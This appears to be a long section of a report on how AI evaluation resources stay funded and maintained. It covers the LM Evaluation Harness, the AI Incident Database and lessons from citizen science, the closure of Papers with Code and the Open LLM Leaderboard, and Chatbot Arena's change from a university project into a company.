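Some AI evaluation tools are open-source projects. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, maintains the LM Evaluation Harness, a program that runs language models through many benchmarks and computes their scores. Researchers and AI companies use it, as did the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models. Without such a tool, each group would have to write its own code for every benchmark, and small differences in wording or scoring could make the results hard to compare.

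Nobody appears to have published a truck factor for the harness. Calculating one by counting every file could make the harness look much safer than it is, because its structure is similar to Homebrew's. Many people have contributed definitions of individual benchmarks, but all of these depend on shared code that loads the models, sends them questions and scores the answers. Someone who added a benchmark three years ago may not know how to repair that code.

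When EleutherAI became a nonprofit in 2023, its backers included Hugging Face and Stability AI, both of which release AI models. It therefore wasn't fully financially independent of the companies whose models people test with its software. This is less worrying for a tool than for a published verdict, since anyone can inspect the code and rerun the test. A more practical concern is that general support for a nonprofit doesn't guarantee that anyone will have time to maintain its software. Research funders tend to reward new results, much as OpenSSL's customers paid for new features.

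If EleutherAI stopped maintaining the harness, other groups could legally copy it and keep developing it. They might be willing to, because many of them need it for their own work, which is also why most people who took over abandoned software did so. But if several groups made separate copies and changed the prompts or scoring rules, scores from different copies might no longer be comparable.

### Where the comparison with evaluators breaks down

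Amazon, Google and Microsoft paid to fix OpenSSL because their own systems were at risk. An AI developer has no such reason to rescue a tracker that gives it a bad grade, and may be better off if the tracker closes. Developers do need tools like the harness, and some want a respected evaluator to vouch for their models, but they can want both without wanting a persistent critic. The closest equivalents of OpenSSL's users are the governments, customers and journalists who rely on evaluations. They might pay, but each could also leave others to pay, as OpenSSL's users did until Heartbleed.

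An evaluator is also much harder to copy than a program. Anybody who copied METR's software would still lack its agreements with AI companies, its secure systems and its staff's experience of earlier tests. They would have to persuade developers to give them access and readers to believe them, and a developer that disliked the old evaluator could refuse to deal with the new one. Test materials may also be hard to pass on, because an evaluator can't publish its secret questions the way an open-source project can publish everything a successor needs. It has to choose a successor privately, which makes it harder for outsiders to notice a bad choice.

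Seventeen of the maintainers who answered Coelho and Valente said they had stopped because their project was finished and needed only occasional fixes, if any. A tracker of current AI models can't be finished in that way while companies keep releasing new ones.

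## The AI Incident Database and what citizen science shows about volunteers

The AI Incident Database is a free public catalog of cases where AI systems harmed people or nearly did, such as self-driving car crashes, wrongful arrests based on facial recognition and deepfake scams. Anyone can submit a report. By November 2025 the catalog covered more than 1,200 incidents, according to VCU's *The AI Incident Database* (2025), a university blog post.

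The AI Incident Database has invited the public to help it keep up with new incidents. Few AI trackers have used volunteers for long enough to show how well this works. Citizen science, in which members of the public collect or sort data for researchers, has a much longer history, and some projects have exact records of how much each volunteer did.

### The database's origins

Sean McGregor, a machine learning researcher, started work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018. Flying had become very safe partly because the aviation industry studied its accidents systematically, and he wanted AI companies to learn from their failures in the same way. He first worked with the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include large AI companies. The database opened to the public in November 2020.

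The companies' involvement affected at least one editorial choice. McGregor's founding paper, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), explains that incidents had no titles, partly because companies and nonprofits would have had trouble agreeing on them. Incidents now have titles, some of which name a company, such as "Uber Autonomous Cars Running Red Lights".

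McGregor and others later founded a separate nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, to run the database. The nonprofit advertised for its first staff in March 2022. Its name reflected a hope that companies and governments would also collect incidents and share them. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), McGregor writes that this hasn't happened as he hoped, and he blames liability law. A company that records how its product hurt someone may be creating evidence for the victim's lawyers. Governments have long collected reports of security flaws, but collecting reports that could expose powerful companies to lawsuits is politically harder. California and the European Union require companies to report only the most serious incidents to the authorities. The database therefore still depends mainly on news articles, legal complaints and other public documents.

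### How a report enters the database

A report is usually a news article, and an incident is the event it describes, so one incident can have many reports. Members of the public submit reports through a form, and each submission waits in a queue until an editor decides whether it describes a new incident, belongs with an existing one, or falls outside the definition. An incident must involve an AI system and alleged harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment. Whoever first reports an incident gets credit for it.

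Some of these decisions are hard. The Mozilla Foundation, which gave the Collaborative an award, described how staff and volunteers debated a fake picture of Pope Francis in a puffer jacket. It had fooled thousands of people, but its creator meant it as a joke.

In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, the editors Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) describe harder cases from their own work. One is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to many families being falsely accused of fraud. Some of their children went into foster care, and the government resigned. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process or when the harm ended, and an editor could reasonably count one incident or thousands. Reports about self-driving cars cause a similar problem because they often group several crashes without enough detail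 to tell them apart.

After an editor accepts an incident, specialists can classify it using two sets of categories. The first, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, covers the type of harm. The second covers the system's goal, its method and the technical cause of the failure, and lets the classifier mark each fact as known or only possible. When Paeth and his co-authors wrote, the database had more than 750 incidents, but only 214 were classified under the first set and 188 under the second. The Georgetown group had intended its classifications partly as a demonstration, so it hadn't necessarily fallen behind. Still, only about a quarter of the incidents had data for analyzing trends in the causes of failure.

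### One person submits most of the incidents

The database has grown quickly since then. It held 874 incidents on January 13, 2025, when researchers downloaded it for *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025). By January 2026 it had more than 5,000 reports.

The 2024 paper thanked 96 people by name for submitting reports, but one of its authors, Daniel Atherton, has submitted far more incidents than anyone else. In mid-2026 the AI Incident Database credited Atherton, its lead editor, with 902 new incidents. Anonymous contributors had submitted 156 in total, and the next named person, former editor Khoa Lam, had submitted 93. If the database kept growing at its 2025 pace, it had roughly 1,400 incidents by then, and Atherton had submitted more than 60% of them.

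The site listed only two incident editors, Atherton and McGregor, whereas four people had written a blog post about their editing in May 2023. The AI Incident Database's blog shows other signs of strain. From September 2022 to July 2023, staff published a summary of new incidents nearly every month, but they published none for the second half of 2023. Atherton has written every summary since April 2024, at first monthly, then every two months, and since late 2025 every three. The database kept growing, so he may have given new entries priority over summaries.

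Researchers at Georgetown and at the University of California, Irvine have collected large numbers of incidents that have not yet been entered in the database. Small details on the site also go out of date. In 2026 it still described Helen Toner, a former board member of the Collaborative, as a member of OpenAI's board, which she left in 2023.

The database probably depends on one person, Atherton, to add new incidents, as AI Lab Watch depended on Zach Stein-Perlman for its scores. But Atherton would be easier to replace than Stein-Perlman was, because the editors have published a guide to their decisions, anyone can download the whole dataset, and there is an organization that could recruit a successor. Old entries also keep much of their value because they record events that have already happened.

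### Paying for the database

Open Philanthropy recommended a $100,000 grant to the Collaborative specifically for maintaining the database. The Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the nonprofit UL Research Institutes, became a partner in 2024, and four of its engineers work on the site.

Costs have risen as more people use the data. McGregor (2026) reported in *Funding the AIID* that hosting costs jumped in December 2025 and wondered whether AI agents were causing some of the traffic. In November alone, the site sent out enough data to copy the entire database nearly 80,000 times. It also had more than 400,000 active users in 2025, none of whom has to pay.

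McGregor doesn't think philanthropy is well suited to maintenance. He has instead looked for sponsors among companies that sell AI risk and compliance services, starting with a one-year trial led by Trustible. Sponsors get early access to data, joint branding and a say in how the database develops.

Sponsorship from compliance companies is safer than money from the developers whose failures the database records, but it still creates conflicts of interest. Compliance companies attract customers when people worry about AI incidents, and they might want the database to use categories that suit their products. Their clients could also appear in the database. A sponsor's influence would matter most in choosing which incidents to include, so leaving that choice entirely to the editors would help.

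### How much work volunteers do

Zooniverse is a website where volunteers help scientists with tasks such as looking for planets in telescope data or transcribing the logbooks of old ships. Sauermann and Franzoni (2015), in *Crowd science user contribution patterns and their implications*, studied daily records from the first 180 days of each of the seven projects that started there in 2010. The projects had 100,386 participants, counting people once for each project they joined, and received 129,540 hours of unpaid work.

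The researchers estimated the value of this work in two ways. At $12 an hour, a typical wage for undergraduate research assistants, it was worth about $1.55 million. At the rates paid for similar tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, it was worth $1.54 million. The average was about $220,000 per project, but volunteers gave the most popular project more than 54,000 hours and the least popular fewer than 1,900.

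Most volunteers did very little. On average, 73% of a project's participants took part on only one day, and together they did 15% of the work. The true share who never returned is probably a little lower, because people who joined near the end of the study had little time to come back. The most active tenth did 79% of the work on average, and at least 71% in every project. They were slightly faster than the others, apparently because of practice, but they did more mainly because they spent more time working.

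Volunteers also did less work over time. New volunteers kept arriving but didn't make up for the early ones who lost interest. Publicity helped for a while, as when *Time* magazine wrote about one of the projects.

Newer studies have found a similar imbalance. *The role of intrinsic motivation in sustaining citizen science participation* examined 13,425 employees who volunteered through one company's program over nearly three years. The median volunteer gave one hour, and the top fifth gave 64% of all the hours. The Gini coefficient measures this kind of imbalance. It is 0 if everyone does the same amount and approaches 1 if one person does nearly everything. It averaged 0.85 in Sauermann and Franzoni's seven projects, and 0.80 in a broader study of Zooniverse cited in *A crowd of BashTheBug volunteers*.

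Suppose 1,000 volunteers complete 10,000 tasks a year, and the most active tenth do 79% of them. Those 100 volunteers average 79 tasks each, and the other 900 average 2.3. Losing one of the top 100 would, on average, remove as much work as losing about 34 of the others.

| Volunteers who leave | Tasks lost | Share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of the top 100 | 790 | 7.9% |
| 50 of the top 100 | 3,950 | 39.5% |
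| 50 of the other 900 | 117 | 1.2% |
| All of the other 900 | 2,100 | 21.0% |

Losing 27 average members of the top 100 would reduce the work done slightly more than losing all 900 of the others. Replacing ten of the top 100 would take about 79 newcomers if they were a typical mix of volunteers, or about 340 if none became regulars. The loss could be even greater if the busiest people left, since the top 100 wouldn't all do the same amount of work.

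The number of regulars, and whether new ones are replacing those who leave, is therefore a much better guide to a project's health than the number of registered volunteers. By that standard, the AI Incident Database is much more fragile than a typical Zooniverse project. If Atherton left and nobody took over his work, the number of new incidents added might fall by more than half.

### The Christmas Bird Count

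For more than a century, the Christmas Bird Count has found new volunteers as old ones left. On Christmas Day 1900, the ornithologist Frank Chapman proposed counting birds as an alternative to a traditional holiday hunt. That year 27 people held 25 counts, according to Audubon's *About the Christmas Bird Count*. The National Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, now runs it with partners such as Birds Canada. In the winter of 2024–25, more than 83,000 people took part in a record 2,693 counts (Audubon, *Summary of the 125th CBC (2024-2025)*).

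The rules are largely there to keep the results comparable. Audubon's *Compiler's Manual* (2025) explains that each local count covers a circle 15 miles across, which the organizers can't move once it is set. Volunteers count on a single day within a fixed window, December 14 to January 5. Audubon encourages each circle to choose the same weekend or weekday every year and to send some of the same people along the same routes.

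Every circle has a compiler, a volunteer who recruits and trains the others, gets permission to enter private land, checks the results and submits them by the end of February. About 53 regional editors, who are also volunteers, then review the data by mid-April, according to Audubon's *Christmas Bird Count (CBC) Regional Editor* (2025). Each region needs 40 to 60 hours of work a year, according to Audubon's *Christmas Bird Count Regional Editor Position Expectations and Responsibilities* (2025), so together the editors provide roughly 2,100 to 3,200 hours of skilled checking. The editors also remind compilers about deadlines and help find new ones.

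This structure suits volunteers well. Most need to give only one day a year, they know the date long in advance, and somebody they know is expecting them. Beginners go out with experienced birders and learn from them. If a compiler quits, it affects only one of nearly 2,700 circles, and the regional editor can help look for a successor. Birdwatching is also a popular hobby, whereas few people read accident reports for pleasure.

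An AI tracker could still copy some of this. It could make each volunteer responsible for one company or one country's newspapers, and hold a review on the same dates every year. It would be easier to find a regional editor of AI incidents for only 50 hours a year than someone willing to take on the whole database.

The bird count also adjusts for changes in the number of volunteers. Each group records how many hours it spent and how far it traveled, because more people will usually see more birds. If a group spots 100 sparrows in 10 hours one year and 150 in 20 hours the next, the number per hour falls from 10 to 7.5, so sparrows may have become scarcer even though the total rose.

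Incident totals need a similar correction. The number of incidents in a database depends on how often AI systems cause harm, how many journalists write about it and how much time the editors have, so a rise from one year to the next could come from any of these. If editors recorded their hours and the news sources they searched, readers could at least account for the editors' effort.

### SETI@home

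SETI@home volunteers had less to do. They installed a program that used their home computers to search radio telescope data for signals from other civilizations. Scientists at the University of California, Berkeley ran the project this way from 1999 to 2020, and more than 5.2 million people took part.

Berkeley stopped sending out work on March 31, 2020, although it still had plenty of volunteers. The SETI Institute's *SETI@home Going into Hibernation* reports that the team stopped because it had analyzed all the data it needed for the time being and because managing the distributed work took too much of its time. The team wanted to finish analyzing the results and publish them.

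That took years. Anderson, Korpela and colleagues (2025) explain in *SETI@home* that the home computers had produced about 12 billion detections, most of them presumably noise or interference from human technology. Software grouped and ranked these into about 20 million candidates, but experts had time to look at only about 1,000. Two scientists eventually reduced these to 100, according to KTVU's *UC Berkeley scientists focus on 100 radio signals*, and astronomers are now checking them with a more sensitive telescope in China. The results appeared in a journal six years after the volunteers' part ended, according to heise online's *SETI@home publishes results from 21 years of distributed computing*.

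SETI@home completed its search and published the results, but its millions of volunteers couldn't speed up the part of the work that only a few experts could do. Similarly, an evaluator that invited the public to submit examples of chatbots behaving badly could receive 50,000 conversations in a month and have only two people qualified to judge which ones mattered.

The scientists also tested their ranking by adding artificial signals, which they called birdies, and measuring how many reached the top 1,000. An incident database could similarly slip articles about known incidents into its queue and count how many its volunteers or software classified correctly.

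### The work that volunteers leave to staff

Volunteer projects usually need paid staff, often because the work is dull, continuous or dependent on access to shared systems. Zooniverse runs mainly on grants. Sauermann and Franzoni warn that organizers may need considerable resources to build a website that is easy and enjoyable to use, recruit newcomers and bring back volunteers who have left. Scientists must also design the tasks and analyze the results. An average project therefore saved less than the $220,000 that its volunteers' labor was worth.

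The Christmas Bird Count has more than 80,000 volunteers but still needs to raise money every year. Audubon supports the compilers, maintains the historical database and pays for the technology that lets researchers use it. Audubon's *Answers to your top questions about the Christmas Bird Count* says that this work has depended entirely on donations since 2012, when participation became free.

People will do some skilled work without a salary, though. The regional editors are knowledgeable birders who check other people's data for free, or occasionally for a small honorarium. The work is limited and predictable, and they can do it at home. A volunteer is much less likely to process a queue every week, fix the website on a Sunday night or answer a company's lawyer.

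### What volunteers can do for AI evaluators

Sauermann and Franzoni suggest that crowds work best when organizers can divide a job into many small, independent tasks and the exact timing of each task doesn't matter. Crowds are less suitable when the same person has to keep working on something for a long time, or when somebody has to watch constantly for new events.

Reporting incidents fits this description well. One person can submit an article without knowing what others have submitted, and a report that arrives a week late is still useful. Volunteers around the world can also notice events in languages and places that a small staff would miss. The main difficulty is that volunteers report what they happen to see, so dramatic cases may be overrepresented.

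Voting also suits volunteers when they are asked which of two answers they prefer, as on Chatbot Arena, but less so when they are asked which answer is correct and most of them don't know.

Volunteers can sort incidents into simple categories, and organizers can have several people check each one. Volunteers can also make some technical judgments. In the BashTheBug project on Zooniverse, volunteers looked at photographs of laboratory plates to find the lowest dose of each of 13 tuberculosis drugs that stopped the bacteria from growing. The researchers found the crowd's measurements accurate and reproducible. The photographs contained the information the volunteers needed, but a news article about an AI failure often doesn't.

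Paeth and his colleagues found that editors often lack basic facts, such as how a system worked or how many people it harmed. More volunteers won't help when only the developer has these facts. Sometimes even the developer lacks them, because it kept poor logs or customers changed the system after buying it.

Volunteers are a poor choice for testing unreleased models. A developer is unlikely to give thousands of strangers access to confidential software, and tests for biological or hacking risks need specialists who can handle dangerous information safely. Developers also sometimes give evaluators only days to finish, and volunteers may not be free then. Volunteers could do part of the work of grading companies' safety policies. They could watch for changes in a policy, but someone with Stein-Perlman's kind of knowledge would still have to decide whether a change mattered.

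Trackers that accept help from the public also need someone to check volunteers' work, even when the volunteers are trusted, because a trusted volunteer added the backdoor to XZ Utils.

### Using software to track incidents

Software can now do some of the work that volunteers and editors do. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor that automatically finds and groups news articles about AI incidents. Because nobody has to submit the articles, it can cover much more news than a small team of editors can. But it can't find harms that journalists haven't reported, and grouping articles is difficult for the reasons the editors of the AI Incident Database gave. Software may treat two similar crashes as one event if the articles include few details, and it may count a single long-running scandal several times.

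*Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes a more modest use. Its software compares a new report with the incidents already in the AI Incident Database and suggests which one it belongs to. An editor still decides, but doesn't have to search through more than a thousand entries first.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify the incidents that people have collected for the AI Incident Database. It applies five sets of categories, including the severity of the harm and the risk level the system would have under the EU's AI Act. This could save a lot of labor. By 2024, people had applied each of the database's own main sets of categories to only about 200 incidents, whereas MIT plans to reclassify the entire database with a better model and revised instructions. Using a model also helps continuity, because a team that changes its categories can apply the new ones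 to every old incident.

The evidence on accuracy is still limited. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently classified 10 incidents, then agreed on a final answer for each. The researchers compared eight language models with those answers, measuring agreement on severity and legal risk on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The two experts themselves reached only 0.31 on severity and 0.56 on legal risk.

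With the original instructions, several models did at least as well as this on severity. On legal risk, four of the eight scored below zero, which is worse than chance. The researchers then used Claude Opus 4.6 to study the models' mistakes and suggest clearer instructions. With these, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the experts' level of agreement on all five sets of categories.

This result looks better than it is, because the researchers improved the instructions using the same 10 incidents on which they then tested them. The comparison also favors the models because MIT compared them with the final answers but compared the experts with each other. Suppose two experts agree on 6 incidents out of 10 and settle each of the other 4 by accepting one expert's answer. They agree with each other 60% of the time, but each matches the final answers 80% of the time on average. A model that matches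 70% of the final answers would beat the 60% baseline and still be less accurate than the average expert.

The researchers also tested consistency by running each model three times on the same incidents. Opus 4.6 gave the same answer 94% of the time on average, and the least consistent model 69%. A consistent model can still be wrong. In the tests on legal risk, 43% of the wrong labels were too high and 57% too low. These errors would partly cancel out in a count of risky incidents, but they would still matter to a company that received the wrong label.

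Newer models will probably make fewer mistakes, but people will still have to define the categories, settle disputed cases and check samples of the results. MIT plans a larger study and intends to set aside some human-reviewed incidents to keep testing the system as it changes. If Atherton stopped collecting incidents and nobody replaced him, MIT's software would soon have far fewer new ones to classify.

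## Papers with Code and the Open LLM Leaderboard, scoreboards run by companies

Volunteers also wrote many of the entries on Papers with Code, a free website where researchers could look up which AI method had scored best on a given task. Facebook (now Meta) bought the site in 2019 and closed it in July 2025. Hugging Face had retired its own free scoreboard, the Open LLM Leaderboard, four months earlier. Both were very popular, but users didn't pay for them, so each lasted only as long as a company was willing to cover its costs.

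### What Papers with Code held

Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor started Papers with Code in 2018. Readers of machine learning papers often had to search elsewhere for the code, if the authors had released it at all. The site linked papers to their code, including versions that other programmers had written independently.

Papers with Code also organized results by task, dataset and metric. Someone interested in object detection could choose COCO, a standard collection of photographs, and see which method had the highest average precision and where to find its code. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) explains that authors could enter their own results and other people could enter results for them. Software also extracted some tables from papers automatically. The site recorded the scores that papers reported without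 rerunning the experiments, so it would repeat any misleading score.

### Growth and closure under Facebook

Papers with Code had more than 18,000 papers and 1,500 leaderboards around the time of the purchase, according to Coursera, which cites a post by Stojnic. The site joined Facebook with assurances that it would remain a "neutral, open and free resource", and the arrangement seems to have worked for some years. Codesota's *Papers with Code* (2026), a history by a rival service, puts the peak at 79,817 papers and 9,327 benchmarks. The two sources may not count exactly the same things, but the site clearly grew a great deal with Facebook's support.

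Jeff Smith, who says he handled the acquisition and then managed the team, wrote in *Reviving Papers with Code* (2026), a discussion on the Hacker News forum, that it was "super sad" that the company abandoned the site's original mission and let it "rot". He didn't say when this began or why the company lost interest. This is one person's recollection, but it is more believable because he was criticizing the outcome of his own deal.

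Papers with Code shut down on July 24 or 25, 2025, according to Codesota's *Papers with Code · Shutdown record*. Meta gave users no warning. Programs that fetched data from the site stopped working, and its address now leads to a Hugging Face page of popular new papers, which doesn't have the old result tables. When the site's news feed disappeared, one programmer asked for it back, and about a year later published a homemade replacement.

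### What the open license saved

Papers with Code published its data under a Creative Commons license that lets anyone copy, change and republish it, even commercially, if they credit the source and release adapted versions under the same license. The last public copy, which includes papers, methods, datasets and results, is still on GitHub. Codesota's *Papers with Code · API* (2026) recommends it to people who need the historical record.

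López-Moreno and colleagues write that the closure destroyed information that nobody can fully recover, including old result tables and links to independent code. That seems too pessimistic about the result tables. Many of them should be in the GitHub copy, although anything users added after the last copy was made may be gone. A bigger problem is that nobody updates the copy, so its list of the best scores from July 2025 is useful for studying the history of AI but not for choosing a method today.

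An open license gives people the right to copy data, but someone still has to copy it before the site closes. Papers with Code had already published its data as files that anyone could download. If an evaluator openly licenses its website but never releases the underlying data, a successor might have to reconstruct the data page by page, or might find nothing left to copy.

The license also didn't give anyone the right to the site's address, so links in old papers could lead to a successor only if the address's owner redirected them. An evaluator that joins a company could ask for a contract that returns its name and web address if the company stops maintaining the site.

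The alternatives on Hugging Face covered less than Papers with Code, which accepted results for models on any platform. According to López-Moreno and colleagues, Hugging Face required models to be publicly available on its own site and to work with the testing software it supported. That excludes companies' private models, including many of the strongest.

### Reviving the site with AI agents

In mid-May 2026 Niels Rogge, who works on open-source software at Hugging Face, launched a new Papers with Code at almost the same web address as the original. He uses AI agents to read papers and build the leaderboards. Rogge wrote in *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (2026) that the site had about 3,000 results after one week. Anyone can submit a paper, and AI then fills in the task, the code and the results.

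In June, Rogge said on Hacker News that he was verifying results himself "for now" and had so far included only influential papers. He doesn't appear to have said since whether anyone has joined him.

Agents now do most of the copying volunteers used to do, but somebody still has to check the results. If comparing a result with the original paper takes three minutes, checking 3,000 results takes 150 hours, or nearly four weeks of full-time work. Agents could easily produce ten times as many results. Rogge would then need most of a year to check them all, unless he found help or checked only some.

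He could save a lot of time by checking the top of each leaderboard first. Suppose the best method on a benchmark really scores 80%, and an agent misreads two of the 200 results. Hardly anyone will notice if it copies a 60 as a 50, but if it copies another 60 as a 90, the site will show the wrong method in first place. Checking the five highest scores would catch the second mistake with little work, though it could miss a good method whose score the agent had copied too low.

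None of this shows whether the papers are right. One commenter in the Hacker News discussion complained that everyone working on object detection claims to have the best model, so users have to test the models themselves. Agents can compare a table with a paper, but somebody has to run the models under the same conditions to settle such disputes.

Automation has probably reduced the total work a lot. But at first one person did all the checking for the revival, while the original site had spread its work among many contributors. The revival also stores papers and backups on Hugging Face, so it again depends on a single company. Smith welcomed the connection and called Hugging Face a better-than-average steward of open-source projects.

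### Why Hugging Face ran the tests itself

The Open LLM Leaderboard began in 2023, after a team at Hugging Face wanted to compare its results with those in papers but couldn't reproduce the published scores. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that the team tested models on the same questions, in the same order and with the same software. The software was EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness.

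Using the same setup for every model was important. Clémentine Fourrier, the leaderboard's lead maintainer, said on the Latent Space podcast episode *Benchmarks 201* that changing only the format of the questions on one benchmark had changed scores by as much as 30 points out of 100. On a site that copies scores from papers, a gap between two models can easily come from the question format instead of the models.

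The Open LLM Leaderboard tested open models, whose files anyone can download, so developers couldn't block a test by refusing access. But it couldn't cover the leading private models. Anyone could submit a model, and about 300,000 people a month used the site. Some startups wrote to thank the team because a high rank had helped them raise money. The prospect of funding also gave developers a strong reason to train their models on the test questions.

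By June 2024 models had reached human performance on several of the benchmarks, some had apparently trained on the questions, and one benchmark's answer key contained mistakes. Hugging Face replaced all the benchmarks with six harder ones. It also adjusted the scores for guessing:

New score = 100 × (raw score − guessing score) ÷ (100 − guessing score)

On a test with two choices per question, guessing gets 50%, so a raw score of 60 becomes 20. With ten choices, guessing gets 10%, and the same 60 becomes about 56. Some models rose or fell by up to 50 places after these changes. The new averages weren't comparable with the old ones, but Hugging Face archived the old results so people could still compare models within the first version.

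### The cost of testing thousands of models

Fourrier estimated in mid-2024 that renting one of the computers that ran the tests would cost about $100 an hour at public prices. Testing a model with 7 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, took about two hours, so it would cost roughly $200. A model with 70 billion took about 20 hours, or roughly $2,000. Developers eventually submitted 3,751 models to the leaderboard's second version. If all of them had been the smaller size, testing each one once would have cost about $750,000.

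Hugging Face paid far less than this because it ran the tests on its own research computers when they were otherwise idle. Fourrier called the leaderboard "a gift to the community". But any research job could interrupt the tests, and the queue sometimes stopped when the computers were full. The second version of the leaderboard let users vote on which models to test first.

The cost also depended on how much text a model produced. Hugging Face's *CO₂ Emissions and Models Performance* (2025) describes models that kept repeating themselves, possibly until they reached the maximum length, because one benchmark had no stop signal. Even a useless answer could therefore take up a lot of computing time.

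Staff time was scarce too. Hugging Face had handed the leaderboard to Fourrier and an engineer, Nathan Habib, about six weeks after it opened. In 2024, a podcast host asked whether users could donate computing power. Fourrier said the team was thinking about letting users pay for their own tests, but that this would take more engineering and the team had been "a bit swamped".

Checking the scoring took still more work. In February 2025, Hugging Face announced in *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* that it had re-evaluated all 3,751 models. The old scoring software had rejected some correct answers to math problems because of their formatting. The correction raised the average math score by 4.66 percentage points and moved some models more than 200 places in the overall ranking, according to *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*. Although the leaderboard had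 run every model the same way, the comparison was unfair because the software penalized some models' formatting more than others'.

### Retirement in March 2025

The leaderboard stopped accepting submissions on March 13, 2025, a month after that correction. According to Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), its creators considered it obsolete because its six benchmarks didn't measure newer abilities in reasoning and acting as agents. In 2024 Fourrier had expected to solve this sort of problem with a third version, and had already started work on it.

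Cost doesn't seem to have been a stated reason, but it could still have made a third version less attractive. Agents often take many steps to finish a task and cost more to test than models that answer multiple-choice questions. The company's researchers would also still have had priority on the computers.

The next day, in a post on Hugging Face's website, burtenshaw recommended several other leaderboards, including Chatbot Arena, and said it was more sustainable to "share the load" than to depend on one company. A developer who had submitted models to the old leaderboard replied angrily that the recommended sites covered only the providers' own models, leaving independent developers nowhere to compete. The loss mattered because few individuals could afford to test their own model against thousands of others.

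In early 2026, Hugging Face launched Community Evals, which is closer to the shared system. Each benchmark can have its own leaderboard, which collects scores from individual models' pages (InfoQ, *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking*, 2026). The system keeps a history of changes, and Hugging Face doesn't have to run every test. But the scores can come from many people, who may not use the same settings.

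### Data without a service

Hugging Face handled the closure of the Open LLM Leaderboard much better than Meta handled that of Papers with Code. It gave reasons, labeled the leaderboard as archived and kept the results online. The leaderboard had covered more than 11,000 models since 2023, according to Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page. Users still had to find another place to test new models, but because of the label they were unlikely to mistake the old rankings for current ones.

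The archived results are still useful for research. Kearns used a large sample of them to study whether benchmark scores reflect general abilities or mostly model size. Old data works well for this question because it is about how scores relate to one another.

### A developer as the owner

Papers with Code belonged to Meta, one of the AI developers whose results it listed. Meta employed its staff and could close the site at any time, so it had no financial independence. There is no sign that Meta changed the rankings in its own favor, and readers could have caught such changes by checking scores against the papers. The risk of bias would have been much greater if the site had run its own tests or made subjective judgments about safety.

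Hugging Face has released models too, but it doesn't train the leading ones, so it had less to gain from any particular ranking. Its staff still had some influence, because they helped choose which models got priority for testing. The leaderboard also drew attention to models on Hugging Face's own site.

Papers with Code lasted about seven years, more than five of them under Facebook and Meta. The Open LLM Leaderboard had a more neutral owner, Hugging Face, but ran for less than two. One likely reason is that a site that records other people's results can add new benchmarks without much work or expense, whereas Hugging Face had to choose new tests, check the scoring software and run thousands of models each time it restarted the leaderboard.

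## Chatbot Arena, a university project that became a company

When Hugging Face retired the Open LLM Leaderboard, it recommended Chatbot Arena as one of the alternatives. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley started the site in 2023, and it soon became the ranking that developers most wanted to top. It is now a company, first called LMArena and later Arena. Unlike Papers with Code and the Open LLM Leaderboard, it has paying customers, but they include developers whose models it ranks.

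### How votes become ratings

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, a 2026 paper that uses Arena's data, describes the site's voting procedure. A visitor types a question and gets answers from two models, which Arena chooses and labels only A and B. The visitor can continue the conversation, then picks the better model, declares a tie or rejects both. The site reveals the models' names only after the visitor chooses.

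Simply counting wins would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that also works for ranking athletes. It gives each AI model a strength, π, and assumes that

P(A beats B) = π_A ÷ (π_A + π_B)

Software then finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. Suppose people compare A and B 100 times and A wins 64. In the best fit, A's strength is 64/36, or about 1.78, times B's. Arena converts strengths to points so that a model ten times as strong as another is 400 points ahead. A's lead is therefore 400 × log₁₀(1.78), or about 100 points.

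The method can also rank models that have not been compared directly. If B beats a third model, C, in 64% of their contests, A should be 200 points ahead of C and beat it 76% of the time. This works only if people ask similar questions in all the contests and a chain of contests links every pair of models.

### From sponsors to paying customers

At Berkeley, the project relied on sponsors. In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a paper about the method, the team thanked 16 of them, including Google, Microsoft and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, but didn't give amounts. Google and Microsoft release their own models, so Arena wasn't fully financially independent even then.

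Two Berkeley researchers, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, and their adviser Ion Stoica turned the project into a company in April 2025. LMArena announced a $100 million seed round, its first large investment, the following month and started selling evaluations in September. In January 2026, LMArena (2026) announced another $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. It said that AI labs and other companies paid for its evaluations, and that OpenAI, Google and xAI used them to improve their models. By October it was worth $3.1 billion and had raised $200 million more, according to HedgeCo's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

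Revenue grew even faster, from an annualized $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Annualized revenue is what a company would earn in a year if it kept selling at its recent rate, in this case about $8.3 million a month. Arena's customers pay for what they use instead of a fixed subscription, so that rate could fall quickly. The research firm Sacra thinks the early revenue probably came from a small number of large customers. If a customer that supplied a fifth of June's revenue stopped ordering tests, Arena would lose about $1.7 million a month.

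Angelopoulos has said that Arena competes for the same money as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI, companies that provide human feedback for training models. Developers therefore pay Arena partly to help them build better models. This gives Arena access to far larger budgets than evaluators usually have, but also makes it a supplier to the companies it ranks.

Arena's voters are unpaid, but they get free use of leading models. They therefore don't need to care about evaluation, whereas someone who submits a report to the AI Incident Database usually does. By January 2026 Arena had more than five million monthly users and 60 million conversations a month. Most conversations don't produce a vote. In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons, and in May it started counting the resulting votes.

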